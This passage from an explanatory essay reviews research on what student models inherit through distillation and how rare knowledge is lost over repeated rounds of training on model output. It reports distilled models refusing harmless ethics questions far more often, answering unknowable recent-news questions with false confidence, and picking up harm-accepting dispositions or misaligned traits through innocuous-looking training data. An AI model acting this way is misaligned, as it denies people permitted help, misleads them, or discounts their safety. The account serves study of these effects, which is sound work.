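A teacher can also leave out an action because it doesn't need to perform it. In *Look Before You LEAP*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in models that answer questions about images. In a large photograph, the answer often depends on a small detail, such as the lettering on a distant sign. Some developers therefore give the teacher an enlarged crop of the relevant area and train the student, which gets only the full photograph, to match the teacher's answers. The teacher is usually a frozen copy of the student, so its only advantage is the crop. The relevant area makes up a median of 1.1% of the student's image data and 68% of the teacher's.

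The original model, Qwen3.5-4B, has a zoom tool and used it on every question in the test. Four published students trained from that model by this kind of distillation used it on 58.7%, 49.7%, 22.8% and 7.1% of questions. They still zoomed in on the right area when the researchers forced them to use the tool, so they had not lost the ability. They used it less often when it was optional because the teacher already has the enlarged detail, so its answers contain no examples of looking for it.

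The students did learn the teacher's confident way of answering. The original model said "yes" to 35.1% of false claims about images, and the four students said "yes" to between 14 and 28 percentage points more. Dai and colleagues explain this by splitting the mismatch between teacher and student into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\, D_{\text{KL}}(T \parallel p) = \mathbb{E}\, D_{\text{KL}}(T \parallel \bar{T}) + \mathbb{E}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\bar{T} \parallel p)$$

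Here $T$ is the teacher's answer distribution for an image, $p$ is the student's, and $\bar{T}$ is the teacher's average over all the images that look the same to the student. Training can shrink the gap between $\bar{T}$ and $p$, but not the gap between $T$ and $\bar{T}$. Suppose two photographs differ only in whether a tiny truck is red or blue, and the teacher is certain of the color in each, but the student cannot tell them apart. The student's best option is to give each color a probability of one half, which leaves a mismatch of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. This calculation does not reward the student for saying that it cannot see the truck clearly.

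Average test scores did little to reveal the students' trouble with zooming. One of the four students, Vision-OPD, averaged 76.75% on six image tests, up from 70.53% for the original model. But on two of those tests, letting the students decide whether to zoom lowered their accuracy by 2 to 7 points, while letting the original model zoom raised its accuracy by 9.5 points.

To repair the habit, the researchers trained a student with two extra signals. The first rewards a zoom according to how much it overlaps with the area the teacher cropped. The second makes zooming more likely on questions that the student gets wrong when it answers directly. The student zoomed on 87.3% of questions with both signals, 33.2% with only the first, 1.9% with only the second and 13.0% with neither. The repair was incomplete, because the new student still said "yes" to false claims 10.2 points more often than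 the original model, and it declined to answer 35.5 points less often when the researchers hid the relevant part of the image.

Text data may have a similar gap. The K2 team's documents combine human code with reasoning written by a model that had access to the finished code. The model didn't need to try a wrong idea, run a test and change course, so a student trained on these documents may see few examples of that.

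A student can copy the habits its teacher shows quite closely. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the sequences of actions that ten coding agents took, such as searching, reading files and running tests. One agent had trained on records of another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a scale from 0 (identical habits) to 1 (no overlap), the two were 0.25 apart, about half the distance between other pairs. The student's actions were also less varied than the teacher's. This is a single pair, and both agents ran in the same software framework, which may account for some of the similarity.

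### Fewer refusals on questions about recent events

A student model can also lose the tendency to say "I don't know". *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with ordinary instruction-trained models of the same type and size. One test used news questions from August to December 2025, after every model's training data ends. A model without access to the news should decline to answer nearly all of them. The instruction-trained models declined 24.52%, and reasoning models produced by distillation declined 8.15%.

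A likely cause is that the teachers' worked solutions nearly always end in an answer. Developers often keep only solutions whose final answer is correct, which removes any example in which the teacher stopped without an answer.

The study does not prove this, because it compares published models that may differ in other ways. It also found that distilled models refused 32.00% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.52% for the instruction-trained models. Distillation therefore seems to have changed which questions the models refuse, and they became less cautious on questions they could not have known the answer to.

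Other ways of making reasoning models gave different results. Models trained by reinforcement learning declined 16.66% of the recent questions, while models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning declined 77.39%. The fine-tuned models also declined 73.55% of questions about 2023 events, which their training data covered, and answered almost none of the rest correctly. All the models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

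### Passing on an absence deliberately

Some researchers want a student to inherit a gap, for example in knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Their experiments compare what happens to the gap in students with and without earlier training of their own. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then used this English-only model as the teacher for two students, the bilingual model and a newly initialised one, which had random parameters and had learned nothing yet.

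Both students learned to match the English-only teacher's probabilities almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. Their outputs alone would have suggested that neither had learned Korean. The researchers then fine-tuned each student on Korean for up to 500 steps. The student that had once learned Korean relearned it quickly, while the newly initialised one learned it about as slowly as the teacher did. The results were the same when the skill was multiplication and division instead of Korean.

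The new student therefore never learned Korean, because the teacher had nothing useful to pass on about it and the student had no other source. A weak pull towards the teacher's rare tokens was not the cause, since the experiment used forward KL. The pretrained student had already learned Korean and only stopped showing it.

Most developers distil into a student already pretrained on a large part of the web, which may make accidental gaps easier to repair. If the teacher never mentions kidney beans, the student may still retain the relevant fact from pretraining, and a little fresh data may be enough to make the student use it again. A student trained only on synthetic text, like the SYNTH models, has no web pretraining to fall back on.

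However, knowledge that never appears in a model's output does not pass to its student, so something that is only hidden in one model can be missing from the next. Lee and colleagues also used standard methods to suppress the bilingual model's Korean, then distilled the result into a newly initialised student. The suppressed model could relearn Korean quickly, but its student could not. In some runs the student was nearly as slow as a model that had never had any Korean in its training data.

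The researchers also tested students between these two extremes by partly damaging the suppressed model before distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the suppressed model's parameters, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to replace. The larger $\alpha$ was, the more slowly the student relearned what was missing, and the more training it needed to recover its other abilities. Replacing a fifth of the old values noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean, but slowing arithmetic required replacing more than half. At its strongest setting, the method made the student as resistant to relearning as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80% of the computing power that retraining needed.

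The method worked less well on a larger pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B, from which the researchers tried to remove knowledge about biological and cyber weapons. The gap became more durable, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about 4.9% on average. The researchers suspect they trained the model too little after the damage, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

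### Traits carried by unrelated data

Training data can also affect traits in the student that the data never mentions. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Nature, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything else from its outputs and fine-tuned a second model on the numbers that remained. The second model then chose owls more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. The researchers call this subliminal learning, and they found that misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way.

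One explanation is that many tiny signals add up. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, score each list of numbers by how much more likely it is under the owl instruction than under neutral ones:

$$G(p, r) = \log P(r \mid s_{\text{owl}}, p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(r \mid s_k, p)$$

Here $r$ is the list, $p$ is the request for it, $s_{\text{owl}}$ is the instruction to love owls and $s_1$ to $s_K$ are neutral instructions. The average of $G$ over lists written by the owl-loving teacher is an average of KL divergences, so it is above zero whenever the instruction changes the numbers at all. In four tests, a single list's score correlated only weakly with its immediate effect on the student (0.05 to 0.27). But when the researchers sorted the lists into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation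 between a group's score and the student's total shift was between 0.77 and 0.85.

The student must also respond to these signals the way the teacher does. Transfer was much weaker when teacher and student were different models, as in the original study. A successor that starts from the same pretrained version as the teacher is more at risk than a competitor's model.

A student may acquire a trait slightly different from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, told teachers to favour a particular colour, city or animal, and measured how the student's probability for each of 30 possible answers changed. One teacher that favoured emerald raised its student's probability for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own, but this is weak evidence because chance alone would put at least one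 of the 29 other answers ahead about 97% of the time. Stronger evidence is that, in all 30 conditions tested, a teacher's trait raised similar answers more than dissimilar ones. A test for only the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss a change in a similar one.

There is a serious objection to all of this. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular shortcut in fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them:

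$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$W_0$ is a block of the original parameters, and $B$ and $A$ are two much smaller blocks that training changes. The factor $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition, and the rank $r$ limits how complex it can be. The preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effects faded at much lower or higher ranks, and they disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters.

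The effect also depended on the instruction given before the questions. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Without that instruction, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the objection applies there.

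It is also hard to measure which traits a student has learned from its teacher. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that traits often rise sharply during training and then fade, so a single test at the end can miss them. Fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no special preference also changed the students' preferences, so a change does not by itself show that a trait came from the teacher.

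Subliminal learning experiments offer suggestive evidence at best about blind spots. The traits they tested were mostly simple, such as a favourite animal or tree, a limitation Nature Asia mentions in its summary of the original study. None of the experiments tested whether a tendency to leave something out can be passed on in the same way. If it can, a developer could remove every document on a subject where the teacher is weak, and the student might still pick up the weakness from the remaining documents.

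### Correct science answers that changed students' choices

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used data much closer to what developers really use. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios. One version learned to accept harm to people in order to reach a goal, and the other learned to avoid it. The two versions and the original then answered the same science, mathematics and engineering questions. The researchers kept only correct answers to questions that all three models could answer, so the three sets of training data covered the same questions and contained no harmful requests or refusals.

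The researchers fine-tuned smaller student models on each set and tested them on ManagerBench, in which a model runs an operation and has to choose between its goal and people's safety. In a second experiment, the students wrote their own answers to 6,943 knowledge questions, and the teacher only scored those answers, using reverse KL. The table gives the share of cases in which the students avoided the harm.

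| Student and method | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on answers | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, trained on answers | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, teacher scores only | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, teacher scores only | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |

The difference did not show in the students' science scores. On questions held back from training, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher scored 64.1% and that of the harm-avoiding teacher scored 64.2%. Granite is an IBM model with a different origin from the Qwen teacher, so this transfer did not depend on a shared starting point.

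Part of the signal was in the roughly 2% of positions where the two trained teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When the researchers left these positions out of the training, the difference between the two Granite students shrank from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and the difference between the two Qwen students shrank from 27.7 to 19.6. Paraphrasing the answers with another model did not remove the difference.

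The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and almost absent when their student was Granite. The students' willingness to comply with openly harmful requests did not consistently follow the teacher's disposition. Tang and Yen also trained small additions to the students' parameters rather than the full models, so their results do not show whether the effect would occur with full fine-tuning. And they deliberately gave the teachers strongly contrasting dispositions. A weakness that developed by accident might be fainter and leave less of a trace.

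In the test, the model is also told explicitly about the risk to people, so the test measures how much weight the model gives to a harm that somebody has pointed out, not whether it would think of the harm unprompted. In the care-home example, this is closer to testing whether a model gives the father's wishes enough weight once someone mentions them than whether it remembers them at all. Still, a student that learns to give a consideration little weight may also raise it less often, and reading the training data would not reveal why.

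Later safety training raised or lowered harm avoidance depending on the method. Fine-tuning on examples of safe answers lowered it to between 3% and 8%. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the original teacher. The rates were 39.3% and 52.1% for the Qwen students, and 65.5% and 72.5% for the Granite students.

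## How gaps grow over repeated rounds of training

A lineage is a series of models in which each one trains partly or wholly on the output of the one before, and each round of training is a generation. If each model passes on most but not all of what it learned, the small losses add up. This is called model collapse, although researchers disagree about what counts as collapse and how likely it is in practice.

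### The 2024 experiments

The best-known study is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024). The researchers used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles cut into blocks of 64 tokens. For each block, the model then wrote the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, had it write another one, and continued for nine generations.

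Later models in the lineage predicted real Wikipedia text noticeably worse than the first one did. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers put a random 10% of the original data back into every round, and predictions got only slightly worse.

Over successive rounds, the first model gave a high probability to more of the text, but there was also more text that it would almost never have written. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This probably caused part of the narrowing, because unusual continuations had little chance even in the first round.

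Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. The main one is sampling, because a finite dataset can miss things by chance. Another is the model's design, which may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The last is the training procedure, which may not find the best version of the model even with unlimited data. They also separate early collapse, in which a model begins to lose the tail, from late collapse, in which its output looks little like the original data and often varies much less.

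### Rare items lost by chance

Sampling error alone can cause collapse. Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly and generates a dataset of the same size to train the next model. A fact that appears once in the first dataset has a 37% chance of being absent from the second, and if it is absent, no later model in the lineage can recover it.

The chance of loss over several rounds follows from the same reasoning. Let $x_t$ be the probability that a fact with one mention is gone after $t$ rounds. The single mention turns into a random number of mentions in the next dataset, and every one of those has to die out in the rounds that remain. For a large dataset this gives

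$$x_{t+1} = e^{\,x_t - 1}, \qquad x_0 = 0$$

A fact with $k$ mentions is gone after $t$ rounds with probability $x_t^k$. The table shows the chance that it is still there.

| Mentions in the original data | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 99% | 79% | 52% |
| 10 | over 99% | 96% | 77% |

This loss doesn't show up in averages taken across many lineages. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows that, for a broad family of simple statistical models, the expected averages of the quantities each model fits stay the same from round to round when it learns only from its predecessor's output. In the simplest case, where the model just copies frequencies, the chance that an item eventually takes over the whole dataset equals its starting share. An item that makes up 1% of the data has a 99% chance of disappearing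 and a 1% chance of becoming the only thing left. Averaged over many lineages, its share would still be 1%, although nearly every lineage would have lost it.

These figures assume that the model does not overrepresent common material. Many language models do, because of instruction training and the sampling settings developers choose. If undercooked kidney beans came up half as often in each model's output as in its training data, the topic's expected share would fall to about 3% of its original level after five rounds, and chance could reduce it further.

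### How lost tails change scaling laws

Developers plan training runs with scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as they add data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, worked out what happens to such a law when the tail is missing. Their simplest model is a student that knows the answer to a question only if that question was in its training data. Questions come up with very unequal frequencies, and the $i$-th most common has probability

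$$p_i \propto i^{-\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is greater than 1. If the student trains on $T$ real examples, its error falls roughly as $T^{-c}$, where $c = 1 - 1/\beta$. If it trains on examples from a teacher that only produces the $k$ most common questions, the error is roughly

$$E \approx T^{-c} + k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

The second term does not contain $T$, so more synthetic data cannot reduce it. Take $\beta = 3/2$ and a teacher that produces the 10,000 most common questions. With real data, eight times as many examples would halve the error every time. With this teacher, the error stops falling much after about a million examples, at roughly 1%. (The formula leaves out constant factors, so these numbers only give the order of magnitude.)

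The teacher need not cut the tail on purpose. A teacher trained on $T_0$ examples has itself missed whatever was too rare to appear among them, which gives $k \approx T_0^{1/\beta}$. Each further generation loses more, and after $n$ generations the error is

$$E \approx T^{-c} + n\,T_0^{-c}$$

so the added error grows in proportion to the number of generations.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. With clean data, the model learned new divisors in bursts as the data grew. With data written by an earlier model, some of the later bursts never happened. A developer watching only the error curve would have seen it flatten, but could not have told which abilities were missing.

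In this theory, a little real data is enough to restart progress. If a share $\pi$ of the examples is real, the plateau lasts until the total reaches about $k^\beta/\pi$. In the example above, 1% real data would end the plateau at around 100 million examples, about a million of them real. After that, the error falls as if the student were training only on the real ones. The synthetic data does no harm beyond using computing power, because the theory assumes that the teacher's answers are correct and the only problem is that some are missing.

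### Fresh supply, copying and change

A more recent study gives a simple way to follow a single item through a lineage. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, borrows from research on how human populations lose skills when people learn by copying each other. An item can be a rare word or a fact, and $q_t$ is the share of such items that generation $t$ still has. In each round,

$$q_{t+1} = F + (1-F)\,s\,(1-u)\,q_t$$

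$F$ is the probability that the fresh data supply the item. With probability $1-F$ they don't, and the next generation can only get the item from the previous one. For that to work, the previous generation must have the item (probability $q_t$), the item must survive the copying (probability $s$, the fidelity), and it must still be true (probability $1-u$, where $u$ is the rate at which the world changes). In a fixed world $u$ is zero, so only the first two conditions can fail.

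If the share stops changing, $q_{t+1}$ equals $q_t$, and solving for it gives the resting point

$$q^* = \frac{F}{1-(1-F)\,s\,(1-u)}$$

Suppose the world doesn't change, the first model has every item, and each round of copying keeps 80% of the previous model's items. Without fresh data, the share of all items that a model has falls to 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and 0.33 over five rounds and continues towards zero. If fresh data supply 40% of all items in each round, the share is 0.88 after one round and 0.82 after two, and it settles near 0.77.

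Better copying slows the loss but cannot stop it. With a fidelity of 0.99 and no fresh data, half of the items are gone after about 69 rounds. With some fresh data ($F$ above zero), the share of items kept settles above zero, but it can be very low. If the fresh data supply one item in a thousand and fidelity is 0.8, the lineage ends up with about 0.5% of the items.

$F$ differs from the share of fresh text. Consider words that would each appear once, on average, in a dataset made entirely of fresh text. Each has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. If only 30% of the dataset is fresh, the chance that a given word appears in that part is 26%. The fresh part therefore contains about 41% as many of these words as an entirely fresh dataset would (26% divided by 63%). This is more than 30% because some of the mentions in the larger amount of fresh text would be repeats.

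### Rare words in Le's lineages

Le first tested this on word trigram models, which predict each word mainly from the two before it. They write badly, but a researcher can check exactly which words they contain. The first model in each lineage trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from either Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each later model trained on a dataset of the same size, combining the previous model's output with a set share of fresh text from the book. Le measured what share of the first dataset's rare words, defined as those outside the 1,000 most frequent, still appeared in later datasets.

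The same study includes lineages of OPT-125m, the model from the 2024 experiments, on the same Wikipedia text. The table gives the results for that model and for the trigram models trained on Darwin. (Those for *Moby-Dick* are within two points on the first measure.)

| Fresh text in each round | Trigram: rare words left after 12 rounds | Trigram: rare words in the fresh text alone | OPT-125m: rare words left after 10 rounds |
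|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 15% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 40% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 60% | 89% |

Even when only 10% of each round's training text was fresh, the trigram lineage kept about half of the rare words. This was far more than the fresh text contained in any one round, because the model-written text still included rare words from earlier rounds' fresh text.

Le could predict the trigram results from the word counts alone, as in the calculation of chance losses above, without fitting anything. The prediction treats a lineage of models like a small animal population, in which a rare gene can disappear because no animal carrying it happens to pass it on. Fresh text is like animals arriving from elsewhere. The largest error in any round was 0.028, on a scale where 1 means all the original rare words remain. Random sampling therefore explains nearly all of the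 loss in these models.

The chain equation with a fixed fidelity is less accurate here. With $s = 0.8$ and no fresh data, it gives 7% after 12 rounds, but the trigram lineage still had 20%. Fidelity rises over the rounds because words with fewer mentions tend to drop out first, and the remaining words are harder to lose. Fresh text also adds mentions, which makes copying more reliable. Le therefore relies on the word counts, not the chain equation, for the trigram models.

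Neural networks can lose rare words through their own errors as well as through sampling. Le also trained small networks that write one character at a time, using a new one in each round. They misspelled most rare words from the start, so their copying was much less faithful than drawing whole words at random. After six rounds, only 4% of the rare words were left without fresh text, compared with 41% with 30% fresh text.

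### Restarting and inheriting weights

In the OPT-125m lineage without fresh text, 59% of the rare words were left after ten rounds, whereas sampling alone would have left 33%. Slightly fewer survived the first round than predicted (75% against 78%), so the model was not copying rare words more reliably than expected. Lost words must have been returning from a source other than the previous round's text.

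The likely source is pretraining. Each generation in this experiment was made by fine-tuning the original pretrained weights (the parameters OPT-125m had after Meta trained it on a large body of text) on the latest dataset. The pretrained model still gave some probability to rare words that had disappeared from the dataset, and a short fine-tuning run did not remove it, so the new model could write a word that the previous model had not.

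Le tested this by comparing lineages that restart from the pretrained weights each round with lineages that inherit the previous generation's weights. Both trained on summaries of language-technology papers from 2023 to 2026, which are newer than OPT-125m's pretraining data, and 30% of the text in each round was fresh. Le then measured how much probability the models gave to rare words in human-written text. The restarted models gave these words about 62% as much probability as a lineage trained only on fresh text did, and the inheriting models gave them about 44% as much. The restarted lineage had nearly stopped getting worse, while the probability that the inheriting lineage gave to rare words was still falling by about 7% per round.

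Starting each round from the previous model's weights should help in principle, because the model keeps what it learned from earlier fresh text. But each round of fine-tuning also overwrites some of its pretraining knowledge, and nothing restores it. The pretrained weights were still useful for predicting the new text, which shared much of its vocabulary with older text.

The result reversed when the pretrained weights had nothing to offer. Le invented 2,000 people, gave each a home city, and generated sentences such as "X lives in Y." The 200 most frequently mentioned people appeared hundreds of times in each dataset, and the 1,000 least mentioned about once each. With 30% fresh text and no changes of address, restarted models named the right city for 19% of people and inheriting models for 65%. Models trained only on fresh text in each round got 55%. A restarted model loses every address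 it has learned and has to learn them again from one dataset, while an inheriting model can add the addresses in each new dataset to those it already has. (When people moved, inheriting models also kept more old addresses.)

Which method keeps more rare knowledge therefore depends on where that knowledge came from. A developer who fine-tunes the same pretrained model in every round starts each time with everything that model learned in pretraining. A developer who pretrains a new model from scratch doesn't start with that knowledge, and the new model can relearn it directly only if the older data are still in the training set. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose paper is discussed next, write that by 2025 no leading language model was known to have started from its predecessor's weights.

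### Replacing or accumulating data

Many of the experiments that raised concern replaced all the training data in every round. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that this is unrealistic, because older text stays available after a model is trained, and new text from people and models is added to it. They cite experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and mathematical work by Kazdan and colleagues, both from 2024, in which average error grew without limit when data were replaced but not when they accumulated.

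The reason is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose each generation estimates an average from $n$ data points and then produces $n$ new ones around its estimate. The first estimate has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original data. With replacement, every later round adds about the same amount of new error, and after $t$ rounds the total is

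$$\frac{t\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only a small part of the whole. By round $t$ it makes up $1/t$ of the data, so its squared error counts for only $1/t^2$ as much. The total is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right)$$

which never exceeds 1.65 times the first error. After 100 rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 100. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis, proves similar results for some simple models, in which collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or earlier data are kept.

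One version of Le's trigram lineages kept every past dataset, and its coverage of rare words stayed at 100%. This was almost inevitable, because the original text was still in the data and coverage only records whether a word is present. The models still got somewhat worse. Their perplexity on unseen text from the book, which measures how badly a model predicts it, rose by a factor of 1.3 for Darwin and 1.4 for Melville.

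Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. Four concern what the model produces: a loss of variety, whole types of data missing or blurred together, a loss of rare cases, or invented data unlike anything real. The eighth is a change in the scaling law.

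The same result can therefore count as collapse in one paper and not in another. In an experiment with an image generator, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

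The 2024 Nature study has a similar problem, at least in the preprint that Schaeffer and colleagues examined. Its theory includes a proof that error grows without limit, but the error grows because the average drifts away from the truth, not because the tail disappears. In its OPT-125m experiment, perplexity rose, fell a little and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which is a real loss but not the runaway failure that newspapers described.

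Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that total collapse can be very slow. In the model that copies frequencies perfectly, the expected number of rounds until only one item is left grows in proportion to dataset size. For a dataset the size of the public web, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

Rare facts can disappear much sooner. A fact mentioned once in the dataset has a 53% chance of being lost within two rounds of replacement, however large the dataset is. A larger dataset mentions any given fact more often, but it also contains many more facts mentioned only once. According to the paper, average error will probably stay under control if real and synthetic data accumulate, but some rare data will probably still be lost, and nobody knows how much or how fast.

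### Small shares of synthetic data

There is a reply to the argument that real data will keep models on track. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, find that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows. The theory behind this concerns regression, in which a model fits a rule to examples. If a share $p$ of the examples follow a slightly wrong rule, the fitted rule ends up a share $p$ of the way from the right rule to the wrong one. With unlimited data, the squared error then approaches

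$$E \approx p^2\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the error of a model trained only on the synthetic examples. More data in the same proportions cannot bring it below this level.

Under the formula, the remaining error is only one ten-thousandth of $\Delta$ with 1% synthetic data, a hundredth with 10%, and a quarter with 50%. A 1% share still changes the scaling law, so it counts as collapse under one of the eight definitions, but in this theory a developer would notice only after nearly all other errors had gone. Dohmatob and colleagues also report the effect in language models trained on a collection of children's stories. Another model had written the stories used as real data, so the experiment mixed two kinds of machine-written text.

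This seems to contradict *A Tale of Tails*, an earlier paper by several of the same authors, in which a small share of real data eventually restores progress. The two theories make different assumptions about what is wrong with synthetic data. *A Tale of Tails* assumes that synthetic examples are correct but incomplete, so real examples can fill the gap. The later theory assumes that synthetic examples contradict the real ones, so the model learns a compromise. A missing fact about kidney beans resembles the first case, while a missing habit such as saying "I don't know" is closer to the second, because confident answers to the same questions train the model against it.

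The kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined a single round of pretraining on mixtures of natural and synthetic text. Rephrased web pages often helped, but textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch often made the results worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. The range of word sequences shrank, though with the right kind of text the benefits could outweigh this loss. Rephrased pages may work better because their human source limits how far they can stray.

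### How much real data is enough

Jangjoo and colleagues found that, in some simple models, adding one outside data point per round can be enough to avoid total collapse, however much of the other data is model-written. The outside point always has some chance of bringing back something lost, so the lineage never gets permanently stuck. But it can still be missing most things most of the time. One fresh document per round would give a very small $F$ for any particular rare fact, and so a resting point close to zero. The researchers also caution that large neural networks work in a very different regime from their models.

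Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, looked at accumulating data in which nobody can tell the real examples from the synthetic ones. Each generation fits a bell curve, in one or more dimensions, to everything collected so far. The estimates approach the truth exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,w_t = \infty$$

where $r_t$ is the share of real data in the batch added at round $t$, and $w_t$ is that batch's share of all the data so far. If every batch is the same size, $w_t$ shrinks roughly as $1/t$. Any fixed real share then satisfies the condition, even 1%. The real share can even shrink towards zero if it does so very slowly, for example in proportion to $1/\ln t$, but $1/\sqrt{t}$ is too fast.

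However, the condition only describes what happens after infinitely many rounds. With a fixed synthetic share $a$ and $N$ data points in total, the squared error of the estimated average falls as follows:

| Synthetic share of each new batch | Squared error falls as |
|---|---|
| Less than half | $1/N$, as with real data alone |
| Exactly half | $(\ln N)/N$ |
| More than half | $1/N^{2(1-a)}$ |

At 90% synthetic data, halving the error takes 32 times as much data. At 99%, it takes about $10^{15}$ times as much, which is infeasible. In simulations that started with 20 real data points, the error at first rose by 25% with 90% synthetic data and by 62% with 99%. After a million points, with 90 to 95% synthetic data, perfectly removing the synthetic examples would have helped as much as a thousandfold increase in data.

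Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with different shares of generated images. For every synthetic share below 100%, the images were better in later rounds than at the start. Without new real images, they never improved, but there was a limit to how much they worsened. Contrary to the theory, the generator stopped improving after a while when the synthetic share was high but below 100%. The researchers suggest that their simple training method or small model may be responsible.

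Pew's estimate for recent web pages is below the threshold of one half, while the known synthetic share of the *K2-Horizon* corpus is already close to it. But a language model is not a bell curve, so nobody should treat one half as a safety limit.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) uses a geometric measure of the distance between distributions and concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. Results on how much is enough depend heavily on whether old data are kept, what each generation of models can represent, and whether the goal is to avoid total collapse or to recover the original distribution.

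### Average error and rare items

Most of the reassuring results concern average error, which says little about rare items. Suppose that rare topics make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the text. The average error $R$ is then

$$R = (1-\varepsilon)\,R_{\text{common}} + \varepsilon\,R_{\text{rare}}$$

If 1,000 topics each appear in 1 of every 100,000 documents, together they make up 1% of the documents. If a model starts with the same error on every topic and its error on these 1,000 doubles, its average error rises by only 1%. A slight improvement on common topics would cancel out that rise.

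Because errors cannot be negative, the error on rare topics, $R_{\text{rare}}$, is at most $R/\varepsilon$, so a limit on average error also limits it. In this example, the limit for rare topics is 100 times looser than the limit on the average, and the limit for a single topic is 100,000 times looser. The limit on the average rules out a general breakdown, but a model that has learned nothing about kidney beans could still satisfy it.

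The bell-curve results are also limited because language does not behave like a bell curve. A bell curve is fully determined by its average and spread, so anyone who estimates both correctly also gets the tails right, including values that never appeared in the data. But a model cannot work out that undercooked kidney beans are poisonous from any amount of information about common recipes if that fact is missing from the data. Schaeffer and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet connected the definitions of collapse that concern lost tails or variety to whether data accumulate.

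Keeping old data guarantees that a rare fact stays in the pool. But if later models never mention it and each round adds as much model-written text as the original pool held, the fact's share of the pool falls to a tenth of its original value after nine rounds. A developer who trains on a fixed-size sample of the pool then has a tenth of the original chance of drawing any particular mention.

Average error understates how much this can harm people who belong to a small group in the data. *Position* (2026), a paper about communities whose languages have little written text online, warns that their dialects and viewpoints often already lie in the tail of the data distribution. A developer could see stable average results while the model gets worse for these users.

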